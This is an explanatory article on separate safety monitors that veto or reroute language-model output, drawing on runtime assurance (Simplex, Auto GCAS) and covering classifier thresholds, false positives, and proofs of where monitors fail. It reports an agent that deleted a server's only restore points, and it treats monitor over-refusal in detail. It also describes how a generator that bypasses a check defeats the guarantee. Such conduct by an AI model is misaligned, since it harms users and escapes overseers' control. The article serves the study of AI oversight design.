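# When a separate safety monitor overrides a language model: how the combination fails and how to design it

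## Background: a model, a monitor and a fallback

Companies that offer large language models to the public often run a separate system beside the main model. Usually this is a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. It scores what users send or what the main model writes, and can block the exchange or pass it to a different model.

Anthropic's Claude Fable models work this way. Automated classifiers check every request to these models. Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5.2 a toxicology question for a drug-design project, and a classifier flags it as biology. The app then runs the request on Claude Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model, in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation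 with Fable models*, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user selects Fable again.

The system has four parts. The *generator* is the main language model, here Fable 5.2. The *monitor* is the separate system that can override it, here the set of classifiers. The *switching criterion* is the rule for when control passes from the generator to the fallback. The *fallback* is whatever responds after the switch. Here it is another model, but it could also be a fixed refusal message or a rewritten version of the output. Anthropic uses more than one fallback. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and requests for offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

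A *veto* is the monitor's decision to stop or replace the generator's output. The *handover* is the transfer of the conversation, with its context, to the fallback. The *return of control*, which control engineers call reverse switching, lets the generator respond again.

The monitor can err by vetoing something harmless (a *false positive*) or by letting something harmful through (a *miss*). Anthropic calls its Fable safeguards "intentionally broad", and at the launch in June 2026 its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told the news site Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* adds that some legitimate scientific and security work would therefore go to Opus too. A broad monitor's false positives are easier to accept when the user gets a weaker answer instead of no answer.

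### A veto is not a refusal

Language models can also refuse requests themselves, because developers train them to, and they write these refusals in their own words. A veto comes from the monitor, which stops the exchange whether the generator would have answered or refused.

A refusal by the generator and a block by the monitor are easy to confuse. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, points out that both reach the customer's software under the same stop reason, "refusal". Another field gives the category of the classifier that fired, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that this field stays empty when the refusal fits no named category. Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback. An auditor who counts only stop reasons will therefore mix up two mechanisms that have different remedies. Changing what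 the generator refuses means changing the generator or its instructions, while the operator can adjust the monitor without changing the generator.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Control engineers built this arrangement for machines long before anyone paired a classifier with a chatbot. They call it *runtime assurance*, and it lets an unverified controller act only while a trusted monitor and a trusted backup can keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains its appeal. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only at odds of about one in a billion, and neural networks are often too complex for engineers to guarantee their behaviour rigorously. With runtime assurance, engineers instead verify the smaller, simpler parts around the network.

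The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s to solve a problem with software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes how factories and armed forces were keeping outdated software because a faulty new version could halt everything. The usual protection against failure, running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote, made the problem worse. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect because the rest outvoted them, and if engineers upgraded a majority, a bug in the new version would make the system fail.

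Simplex drops the requirement that the new and old controllers issue the same commands, and requires only that both respect the same safety limits. The new controller runs the machine, and a trusted safety controller takes over if the machine leaves its normal operating range. To demonstrate this, the team balanced an inverted pendulum under computer control and invited audience members to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. The team reported that control of the pendulum could get better but not worse. Three years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a machine for making semiconductors.

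Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates it with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items, while a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. The same component then checks that the result is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

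Unlike a sorted list, a steering command is often hard to check. According to Sha, the system can safely carry out a command of unknown quality if the simple fallback controller could still recover from the resulting state. The states from which the fallback can keep the system safe form the *recoverable set*. The system must switch to the fallback while it is inside that set, before it reaches the edge. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, Foo compares switching later to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

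In the terms that Hobbs and colleagues use, a Simplex system has five parts:

- the *plant*, which is the machine under control;
- the *primary* or *advanced controller*, which performs well but lacks full verification;
- the *backup controller*, which can bring the plant back to safety;
- the *monitor*, which checks for an approaching breach of the safety limits;
- the *decision logic*, which chooses whose command reaches the plant.

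Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, set out what an engineer must prove about such a system. The starting state must be safe. The plant must stay safe while the advanced controller runs, and whenever a check finds that the monitor's condition has failed, the plant must still be in a state the backup can handle. From any such state, the backup must keep the plant safe for as long as it runs. The proof must also account for changes in the plant between checks. The method requires only a little knowledge of the untrusted advanced controller. In their example of a braking vehicle, the controller is a black box except for a known limit on its acceleration.

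### Auto GCAS: a backup that pulls up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses these parts in a fighter aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to reduce crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

Hobbs and colleagues describe a save in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

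Here the human pilot is the primary controller. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path reaches the buffer, the system takes over. The F-16 version has a single preset recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

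The switching criterion thus depends on whether the backup could still recover the aircraft. The pilot may fly as aggressively as the mission demands until recovery is almost impossible. An aircraft in a steep dive may be outside the recoverable set before it hits anything, because no pull-up within the airframe's limits would prevent a crash.

The developers also ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Based on a 1995 study of when pilots themselves would pull up, the developers counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

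Testing established trust in the backup. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

### Switching and filtering

Auto GCAS takes the controls away completely. Other runtime assurance systems leave the primary controller in charge and change its command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues write the standard version as a small optimisation problem, which the system solves afresh at each step:

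choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖², subject to *BC*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every *i*

Here *x* is the current state of the machine, *u*_des is the command from the primary controller, and *u* is the command that reaches the machine. Each *BC*ᵢ is a *barrier constraint*, a condition that keeps the machine inside its safe set. The filter passes *u*_des through unchanged if it satisfies every constraint, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does.

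A switch is simple but abrupt, and near the boundary it can cause *chattering*, rapid switching back and forth between the two controllers. A filter intervenes more smoothly but needs more computation and a mathematical model of how commands move the machine.

Both have counterparts in language. Fable's move to Opus is a switch. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives an example closer to filtering. An AI assistant is helping someone in a conversation that could end in a microwave accident, and the safety filter changes its instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl, leaving the rest of the advice as it was. "Nearest" is harder to define for text than for steering. Engineers can measure the distance between two steering commands, but changing one word in a sentence can leave its meaning alone or reverse it.

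The terminology in this field is loose. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines a "safety filter" as a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening, but the filter it describes switches to the fallback whenever the monitor's value drops to zero or below. Here, *switching* means that something else takes over, and *filtering* means making the smallest sufficient change to the generator's own output.

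### What carries over to chat moderation

Runtime assurance appeals to AI developers mainly because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls such assurance *generator-independent* and covers language-model planners along with other unverified controllers. In principle, a company can retrain or replace the generator without repeating the safety case, which helps when new versions arrive every few months. The paper also warns that no one had stated precisely when this independence holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it.

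The comparison is looser elsewhere. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, observe that systems built on language models typically lack certified operating regions, verified fallbacks and formally specified switching conditions. Pandya and colleagues add that most guardrails for language models only detect a problem and don't specify what should happen next. Fable's handover does specify this, but it goes to another language model rather than to a manoeuvre worked out in advance. The table compares the parts, using Fable as the example of chat moderation.

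| Control engineering | Chat moderation | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Plant: the aircraft and its surroundings | The conversation, the user, and what the user does with the answer | Equations that predict the next state |
| Primary controller: the pilot or an advanced program | The generator, Fable 5.2 | Nothing important; both lack full verification |
| Monitor: measures the state and predicts a breach | Classifiers that score text | A direct measurement of how close harm is |
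| Decision logic: switches while recovery is still possible | A rule that blocks a flagged request and picks a fallback by category | A criterion derived from what the fallback can do |
| Backup controller: a tested roll and pull | Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or a fixed refusal | Verification; Opus has safeguards of its own and can also be blocked |
| Recoverable set | None | The whole concept, unless someone defines it for text |
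| Release condition: the path is clear of the ground | The user selects Fable again | A measured sign that the danger has passed |

Auto GCAS guards against a pilot's lapse, so it does not face an opponent who adapts to defeat it. Fable's classifiers guard mainly against misuse by the person asking, who can reword a request and try again. The two fallbacks are also safe for different reasons. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 can take over the high-risk requests because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. That can be a sound reason to trust a fallback, but it needs fresh evidence as users find new ways to get more out of the model.

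The comparison raises four questions for the designer of a monitored language model. The first is when to switch to the fallback, since a classifier's score doesn't measure danger as directly as an aircraft's distance to the ground does. The second is how to hand over control, since a fallback model has only the context it receives, whereas the state of a diving F-16 is present in its motion. The third is what the overridden model is told about the veto. This question rarely comes up for a conventional controller, but it matters for a model that receives the conversation as input and may resume it. The fourth is how the pair behaves when conditions change. New kinds of requests from users or new models from developers can cause a *distribution shift*, in which inputs and outputs differ from those on which the generator or the monitor was trained and tested.

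## State what the monitor must guarantee, and whether text allows it

Before choosing when to switch, a designer has to say what the monitor guarantees. "The monitor blocks harmful content" only describes a purpose. A Simplex guarantee is a proof that the system never enters certain states, whatever the advanced controller does. The proof rests on premises that engineers can check for a car or a drone. Some of these premises also hold for an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as a payment system or a command line, but few hold for a paragraph of advice.

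### Why a Simplex guarantee holds

For simple machines, engineers can write the recoverable set as a formula. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall, which at 100 miles an hour and two feet away can no longer avoid a crash. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the recoverable set contains the states where

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

Turning such a condition into a proof of safety takes five premises:

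1. A failure set, which contains the states that must never occur. For the car, this is contact with the wall.
2. A model of how the state changes, so that the monitor can predict where a command leads.
3. A recoverable set, from which the backup controller can avoid failure indefinitely.
4. A switch to the backup while the next state is still recoverable.
5. No path around the gate, so that every command passes the check before it reaches the machine.

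The recoverable set looks hard to compute, because "indefinitely" covers an infinite future. Engineers get round this with a *backup set*, a small set of states in which the system can stay safe for ever. Examples are a parked car, an aircraft flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the system into the backup set within a time *T* without failing on the way:

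*R* = { *x* : *φ*(*t*, *x*) ∉ *F* for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and *φ*(*T*, *x*) ∈ *B* }

Here *F* is the failure set, *B* is the backup set, and *φ*(*t*, *x*) is the state after the backup has run for time *t* from state *x*. A finite simulation can test this condition. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), which compares three current methods, builds on much the same definition.

The simplest switching rule looks one step ahead. In the version from *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), the command *u* that reaches the machine is

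*u* = *u*_des if *x*⁺(*u*_des) ∈ *R*, and *u* = *u*_backup otherwise

where *u*_des is the advanced controller's command and *x*⁺(*u*_des) is the predicted state one step later. The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in *R*. If the proposed command keeps it in *R*, the command goes through. If not, the backup acts, and from any state in *R* the backup can keep the system in *R*. The system therefore never leaves *R*, and *R* contains no failures.

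Real monitors check only at intervals, and the backup needs time to take over. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, therefore use a stricter rule:

switch to the backup if Reach(*s*, ∗, 2Δ) ⊄ *φ*_safe

Δ is the time between checks, and Reach(*s*, ∗, 2Δ) is the set of all states the system could reach from *s* within two such intervals. The asterisk stands for any command. The backup must be able to keep the system inside *φ*_safe. The rule covers two intervals because the advanced controller may run for one interval before the next check, and the backup must then act before the system can leave *φ*_safe. In their drone example, the monitor checks every 150 milliseconds, so the rule covers the next 300 milliseconds.

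The asterisk means engineers need to know only which commands the advanced controller could issue. That works for a drone, which can't travel far in 300 milliseconds. But a chat model can write any sentence in its next reply, so a harmful state is always within reach and this rule would block every reply. A text monitor therefore has to check the specific output the generator proposes before anyone receives it.

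*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* shows that if the last premise fails and the generator can bypass the gate with probability *p*, the chance of an unsafe action is at least *p* times the rate at which the generator chooses unsafe actions. A rule that skips the check whenever the generator reports high confidence is a bypass even if the software has no flaw, because a bad generator can always report high confidence.

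If the premises hold, the paper bounds the probability of any violation over the whole run:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimate of it. Each *ε*ₜ is the probability that the approval step makes an error at time *t*, and *η* is the risk that remains in the design-time proof. The bound does not depend on the generator, provided that the monitor certifies a whole set of allowed outputs at once, because a generator that retries can defeat a check calibrated on single outputs. Classic Simplex measures the state fully and applies a fixed rule, which leaves only *η*. A monitor for text can also apply a fixed rule, but its estimate of the situation may be badly wrong, in which case Γ is the largest term.

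### Checking the plan instead of proving the backup

The classic design needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. For machines with nonlinear dynamics there is no direct way to construct one, and a fallback language model is harder still. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks while the system runs. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under software control.) At each step:

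1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller, which may also be unverified, extends that command into a plan that ends in something the machine can safely do for ever, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the plan that the monitor has in storage.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
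5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

The system starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one. Both controllers can give wrong commands, or none, without breaking the guarantee. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle towards each other. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew alone, but the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart when the Black-Box Simplex monitor was added.

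A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second property they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and the backup and the monitor find every safe plan that exists.

The design still requires an accurate model of the machine so that the monitor can simulate each plan, and nobody has such a model of a conversation. An operator can still use one part of the idea by storing a reply that people have reviewed in advance and sending it whenever a check fails or runs out of time. That reply remains safe indefinitely if the only failure is giving away dangerous information, but it may not be safe if the user needs urgent help.

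### An agent with a bank account

Agents come closest to meeting the premises, because many of their failures are measurable. Pandya and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that must never let the user's bank balance fall below the monthly cost of living. They define a *failure margin* ℓ(*s*), the signed distance from the current state *s* to failure. If the cost of living is $2,000 and the balance is $2,600, the margin is $600. The margin measures money in the account, so the wording of the agent's messages can't change it.

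The margin describes only the present. To account for the future, Pandya and colleagues define a safety value function:

*V*(*z*) = max over *π* of ( min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) )

Here *z* is the agent's internal summary of what it has observed and done, and *π* is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *V*(*z*) measures the closest the agent comes to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failure from now on. The safe set contains every *z* for which *V*(*z*) is at least zero.

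Suppose the agent has just placed a $700 order that the bank will charge on Friday. Today's margin is still $600. If the agent can cancel the order, the value is also $600. If it can't, the balance will fall to $1,900, the value is −$100, and the account has already left the safe set, even though no money has moved. A classifier that reads only the message "Your order is confirmed" can't detect this.

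The monitor scores a proposed action *a* as

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = min{ ℓ(*s*⁺), E[*V*(*z*⁺)] }

The score is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the average value of the situations that could follow. If the score is zero or below, the fallback takes the highest-scoring action instead. The monitor and the fallback use the same calculation, so the criterion for switching depends on what the fallback can do, as in Auto GCAS.

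Three things weaken the guarantee in practice. The summary *z* may fit several real balances, and a strict guarantee would require all of them to be safe. The score uses an average, so many good outcomes can hide a rare disaster. Pandya and colleagues approximate the value function by training, so their results in simulated driving and shopping are evidence that the method works but don't prove it.

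Some limits can be enforced without a learned model. A payment system can reject every transfer that would take the balance below $2,000. Closing every path around the check is harder. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) considers two agents that share a budget of $100,000 but act independently. If both check the budget at the same moment and then spend $60,000 each, both checks pass and the total is $120,000. The paper proposes an architecture in which any change to the shared state provably preserves the limit.

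Other failures are just as concrete but harder to recognise in a command. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space on a database server. It finds a directory named "active", takes this to mean backups still being written, and deletes the contents, which were the only current restore points. A conventional access check would have allowed this because the agent had permission and the command was well formed. He and Yu instead send such proposals to a panel of different AI models, and a gate carries out only what the panel approves. With ambiguous cases excluded, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe proposals in their tests, against 18.5% for a single model. The gate can enforce the voting procedure with cryptographic signatures, but the panel can still misjudge a proposal, and He and Yu say that they do not aim to prove "absolute semantic safety".

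### What changes for a paragraph

For chat, the failure set is already hard to define, because whether a reply fails depends on the listener as well as the text. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic waiting room. Generic advice could make a distressed person feel dismissed and worsen their anxiety, while the same words might help another patient.

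The other premises depend on the kind of harm. Once a user has read instructions for making a weapon, no later message can undo the disclosure, but withholding the text beforehand is enough to keep the system safe. The designer therefore hardly needs a model of the future, and nearly the whole problem is recognising the dangerous text. Other harms build gradually. Ramnauth and colleagues describe conversations in which each reply is acceptable but the system drifts into giving advice outside its role or escalates the user's emotions. A monitor would need to predict where such a conversation is heading, and there is no equation for making that prediction.

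Some researchers supply the missing equations by looking inside the model. While a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which changes with every *token* (a word or part of a word). Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train a classifier *b*(*h*) that should be positive when the hidden state *h* belongs to a safe response. Whenever the state would cross the boundary, they make the smallest change that satisfies

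∇*b*(*h*) · *u* + *αb*(*h*) ≥ 0

where *u* is the rate at which the hidden state changes and *α* sets how strongly the method corrects it. This is the filtering method from control engineering, with the hidden state in place of an aircraft's position. Across four families of models and ten kinds of attack, it substantially reduced the attackers' success.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* and prove that generation keeps a set distance from the boundary. Their proof assumes technical conditions on the model and the classifier, and they illustrate it by simulation on a small model.

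Both methods guarantee something about a classifier's score, so whether they protect anyone depends on how the classifier learned its boundary. Tran and colleagues label each response as safe or unsafe and give that label to the hidden state at every token, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe response become "unsafe" examples. They state that their guarantees depend on the learned boundary capturing the intended safety property. A harmful reply can therefore meet the guarantees if the boundary fails to capture that property.

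### When the monitor cannot tell two cases apart

Even a perfect classifier can't use facts that it never receives. Imagine two people who ask what dose of a common drug is fatal. One is a nurse checking a prescription, and the other plans to poison someone. The answer is acceptable in the nurse's case and unacceptable in the poisoner's. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves that any monitor in this position must satisfy

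*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

- *ᾱ* is the allowed risk, an upper limit on the probability that the answer gets through in the harmful case.
- *β* is the loss of usefulness, the probability that the monitor withholds the answer in the benign case.
- *δ* measures how much the two cases differ in what the monitor receives. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observation in the two cases. If the monitor receives the same thing in both, *δ* is 0. If the observations never overlap, *δ* is 1.

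The proof starts with the harmful case, in which the poisoner gets the answer with probability at most *ᾱ*. Replacing the poisoner with the nurse changes the probability of any decision by at most *δ*, because the monitor's decision depends only on the text. So the nurse gets the answer with probability at most *ᾱ* + *δ*.

If *δ* is 0.1 and the operator allows a risk of 0.05, the nurse gets an answer at most 15% of the time. The table gives the limit for other values.

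| Difference between the cases (*δ*) | Benign case served at most, if allowed risk is 0.05 | Benign case served at most, if allowed risk is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% |

A better decision rule can't overcome the limit, because the proof holds for every rule. More information can help only if it differs between the cases. The monitor could have the system ask why the user wants to know, but the poisoner can also claim to be a nurse.

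The theorem applies to a particular pair of cases, not to average performance. A monitor can catch 99% of harmful requests overall and still face this limit on the few that look just like legitimate ones. Nor does it follow that the system can't be safe. The paper leaves a designer three options:

- Rule out the harmful case in advance. A hospital could offer the service only to staff whose identity it has checked.
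- Give an answer that is acceptable in both cases, such as the normal dose and the number of a poisons helpline.
- Hand the request to the fallback.

An operator could also choose to accept more risk, for example because the answer is in any pharmacology textbook. The formula then shows how much usefulness the operator can gain in return.

Experiments show similar overlap. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on 450 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject. A probe could score a harmful request above its harmless partner but below harmless requests on other subjects, so no single threshold separated the two groups well. With a threshold set on broader data, the probe for one Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. This shows that a probe that does well on broad tests can fail almost completely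 on close pairs. The experiment doesn't measure *δ*, because a better monitor might extract more from the same text.

### When the check takes too much computation

Sometimes the monitor has all the information but too little computing power to use it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that have no access to a model's internal structure. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, certain harmful prompts can't be distinguished from innocent ones by any such filter that is much faster than the model. Broadly, this is because working out what such a prompt means takes more computation than the filter has.

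The speed gap is realistic because operators want a monitor that uses much less compute than the generator. Ball and colleagues ask why an equally capable monitor shouldn't replace the generator, and how anyone would establish that such a monitor was safe.

They prove a related result for outputs. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result matters mainly where harm is hard to judge from the text, as in their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of clients.

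Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may be contrived. They reply that cryptographers have often dismissed weaknesses as artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Even so, a proof that some models defeat every low-compute filter gives little information about how often a deployed filter fails. It does rule out a general guarantee that a low-compute external filter will work for any generator, and that guarantee is what makes runtime assurance attractive.

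*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) adds a limit that no amount of computing power removes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A monitor therefore can't always determine whether code written by a model would ever delete a user's files. It can block everything it can't verify, but according to the paper, what it blocks may be needed for safety. For example, it might block a security patch that it can't verify.

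### What control theory can still enforce

Researchers disagree about how much of this engineering tradition applies to language models. Pandya and colleagues treat agent safety as a control problem and expect control theory to supply both the monitor and the recovery. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that robotics offers enforceable limits on whole conversations, whereas existing methods mostly lower average risk. But they concede that their framework gives no absolute formal guarantees, because it must estimate the state of the interaction and turn social norms into rules.

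Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using large general-purpose models only as assistants in vehicles and robots. A model could interpret a scene or propose a plan, but other software would check its output wherever engineers can formally specify what "correct" means. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) also calls for guarantees, but defines them as bounds on probability.

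In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) test whether an AI adviser in an industrial plant proposes acceptable actions. A model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend something that exceeds its authority or relies on a faulty sensor. Like Simplex, their framework separates the untrusted model from an independent check, but they state that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified runtime-assurance system. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language-driven controllers as an open question, because the failures come from faulty reasoning and not from broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

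Both groups accept that a gate can enforce a condition it can measure, and neither has a proof that covers the meaning of free text. A designer should therefore decide, for each harm, whether the gate can measure the failure. For the shopping agent, engineers can prove that no payment through this system takes the balance below $2,000, and that guarantee still holds if the generator changes. For the agent's advice on whether a toy is safe for a two-year-old, the designer can only report how often the monitor missed bad advice in a particular test. That rate applies only to the generator tested, so a new generator requires a new test.

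## Set the threshold for a veto

When designers can't prove that a monitor catches every harmful reply, they have to measure how often it errs and choose which errors to accept. The classifier scores each request or reply, and the operator makes that choice by setting a *threshold*, the score at which a veto is triggered.

### From a score to a veto

If *s*(*x*) is the score for a text *x* and *τ* is the threshold, the rule is

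veto *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful texts that score at or above the threshold *τ*, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that do. Lowering *τ* generally raises both rates, so the monitor catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the designer needs a better classifier or more information about the request.

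A monitor applies this rule repeatedly when it follows a reply as the generator writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind from Anthropic. A language model generates training examples for a classifier from a *constitution*, a written list of rules that sets out permitted and forbidden content. At every token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. A long harmless reply therefore has more chances to set off the monitor than a short one.

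Averaging the monitor's scores over several tokens reduces such accidents, because a single odd word is then unlikely to stop a reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens and use a running average in operation.

One way to choose *τ* is to fix the acceptable false-positive rate first and then catch as much as possible within it. Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for a classifier that reads the user's input and one for a classifier that reads the output. They tried many combinations and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while the whole system stayed within three limits:

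- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations;
- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat questions;
- at most 5 percentage points extra on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

A limit of this kind holds only for the texts the designer measured it on. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false positives more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A threshold calibrated on everyday chat can therefore be much too strict for a chemist.

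### Most vetoes stop harmless requests

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 99% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It therefore vetoes 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its vetoes are correct.

In general,

P(harmful | veto) = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the *base rate*, the share of requests that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. When *π* is tiny, *f* largely determines the result, as the table shows for the same million requests.

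| False-positive rate | False vetoes | Correct vetoes | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Perfect detection would add only one correct veto.

When harmful requests are as rare as in this example, an auditor can learn little from a published veto rate. The monitor vetoes 0.51% of all requests, and it would still veto 0.50% if it stopped detecting harmful requests altogether. Almost all of its vetoes are false positives, so the operator has to measure misses separately on requests known to be harmful.

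A low share of correct vetoes doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, a veto is worthwhile when

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false veto)

A veto threshold of 2% is justified only if a miss is at least about 50 times as harmful as a false veto. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but a rude joke probably doesn't.

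Because this average can still hide a poor tradeoff, the designer should judge each tightening of the threshold by the extra catches and false vetoes it adds. Suppose a higher threshold detects 95% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Moving from there to 99% and 0.5% catches four more harmful requests and adds about 4,000 false vetoes, or 1,000 for each extra catch.

### Long sessions and several monitors

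Small rates per request grow over a conversation. If the monitor vetoes a share *v* of requests and the turns are independent, the share of *n*-turn sessions with at least one veto is

1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ

With *v* at 0.25% and 20 turns, this gives 4.9%. For an agent that takes 200 steps, it gives 39%.

Turns in a real session aren't independent, because people stay on a subject. A toxicologist may get a veto on every question while thousands of other users never get one. If all the vetoes fell in the same sessions, only 0.25% of 20-turn sessions would contain any, but every turn in those sessions would be vetoed. An operator should therefore report veto rates by profession or subject as well as the overall average.

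Adding monitors can also raise the false-positive rate. If three monitors each have a false-positive rate of 0.2% and any of them can veto, the combined rate is 0.2% if they all flag the same harmless requests and 0.6% if they never overlap. Fable has separate classifiers for several subjects, so each new one can add to the wrongful refusals that users have to tolerate. It may also improve detection less than expected if the monitors miss the same harmful requests. That is a reason to set limits for the whole system, as Sharma and colleagues did, instead of tuning each classifier alone.

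### Escalating before refusing

The choice of subjects a monitor covers can matter as much as its threshold. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that prioritized resistance to attack, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version covered only chemical weapons and used many more examples of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Under 5% of automated attacks succeeded against it, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers. When the same method used the prototype's broader rules, its false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

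A *two-stage check*, or cascade, reduces both refusals and compute. The first classifier uses little compute and scores everything. It can't veto, but it passes any case above a low threshold to a stronger classifier, which decides. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones for heavier computation.

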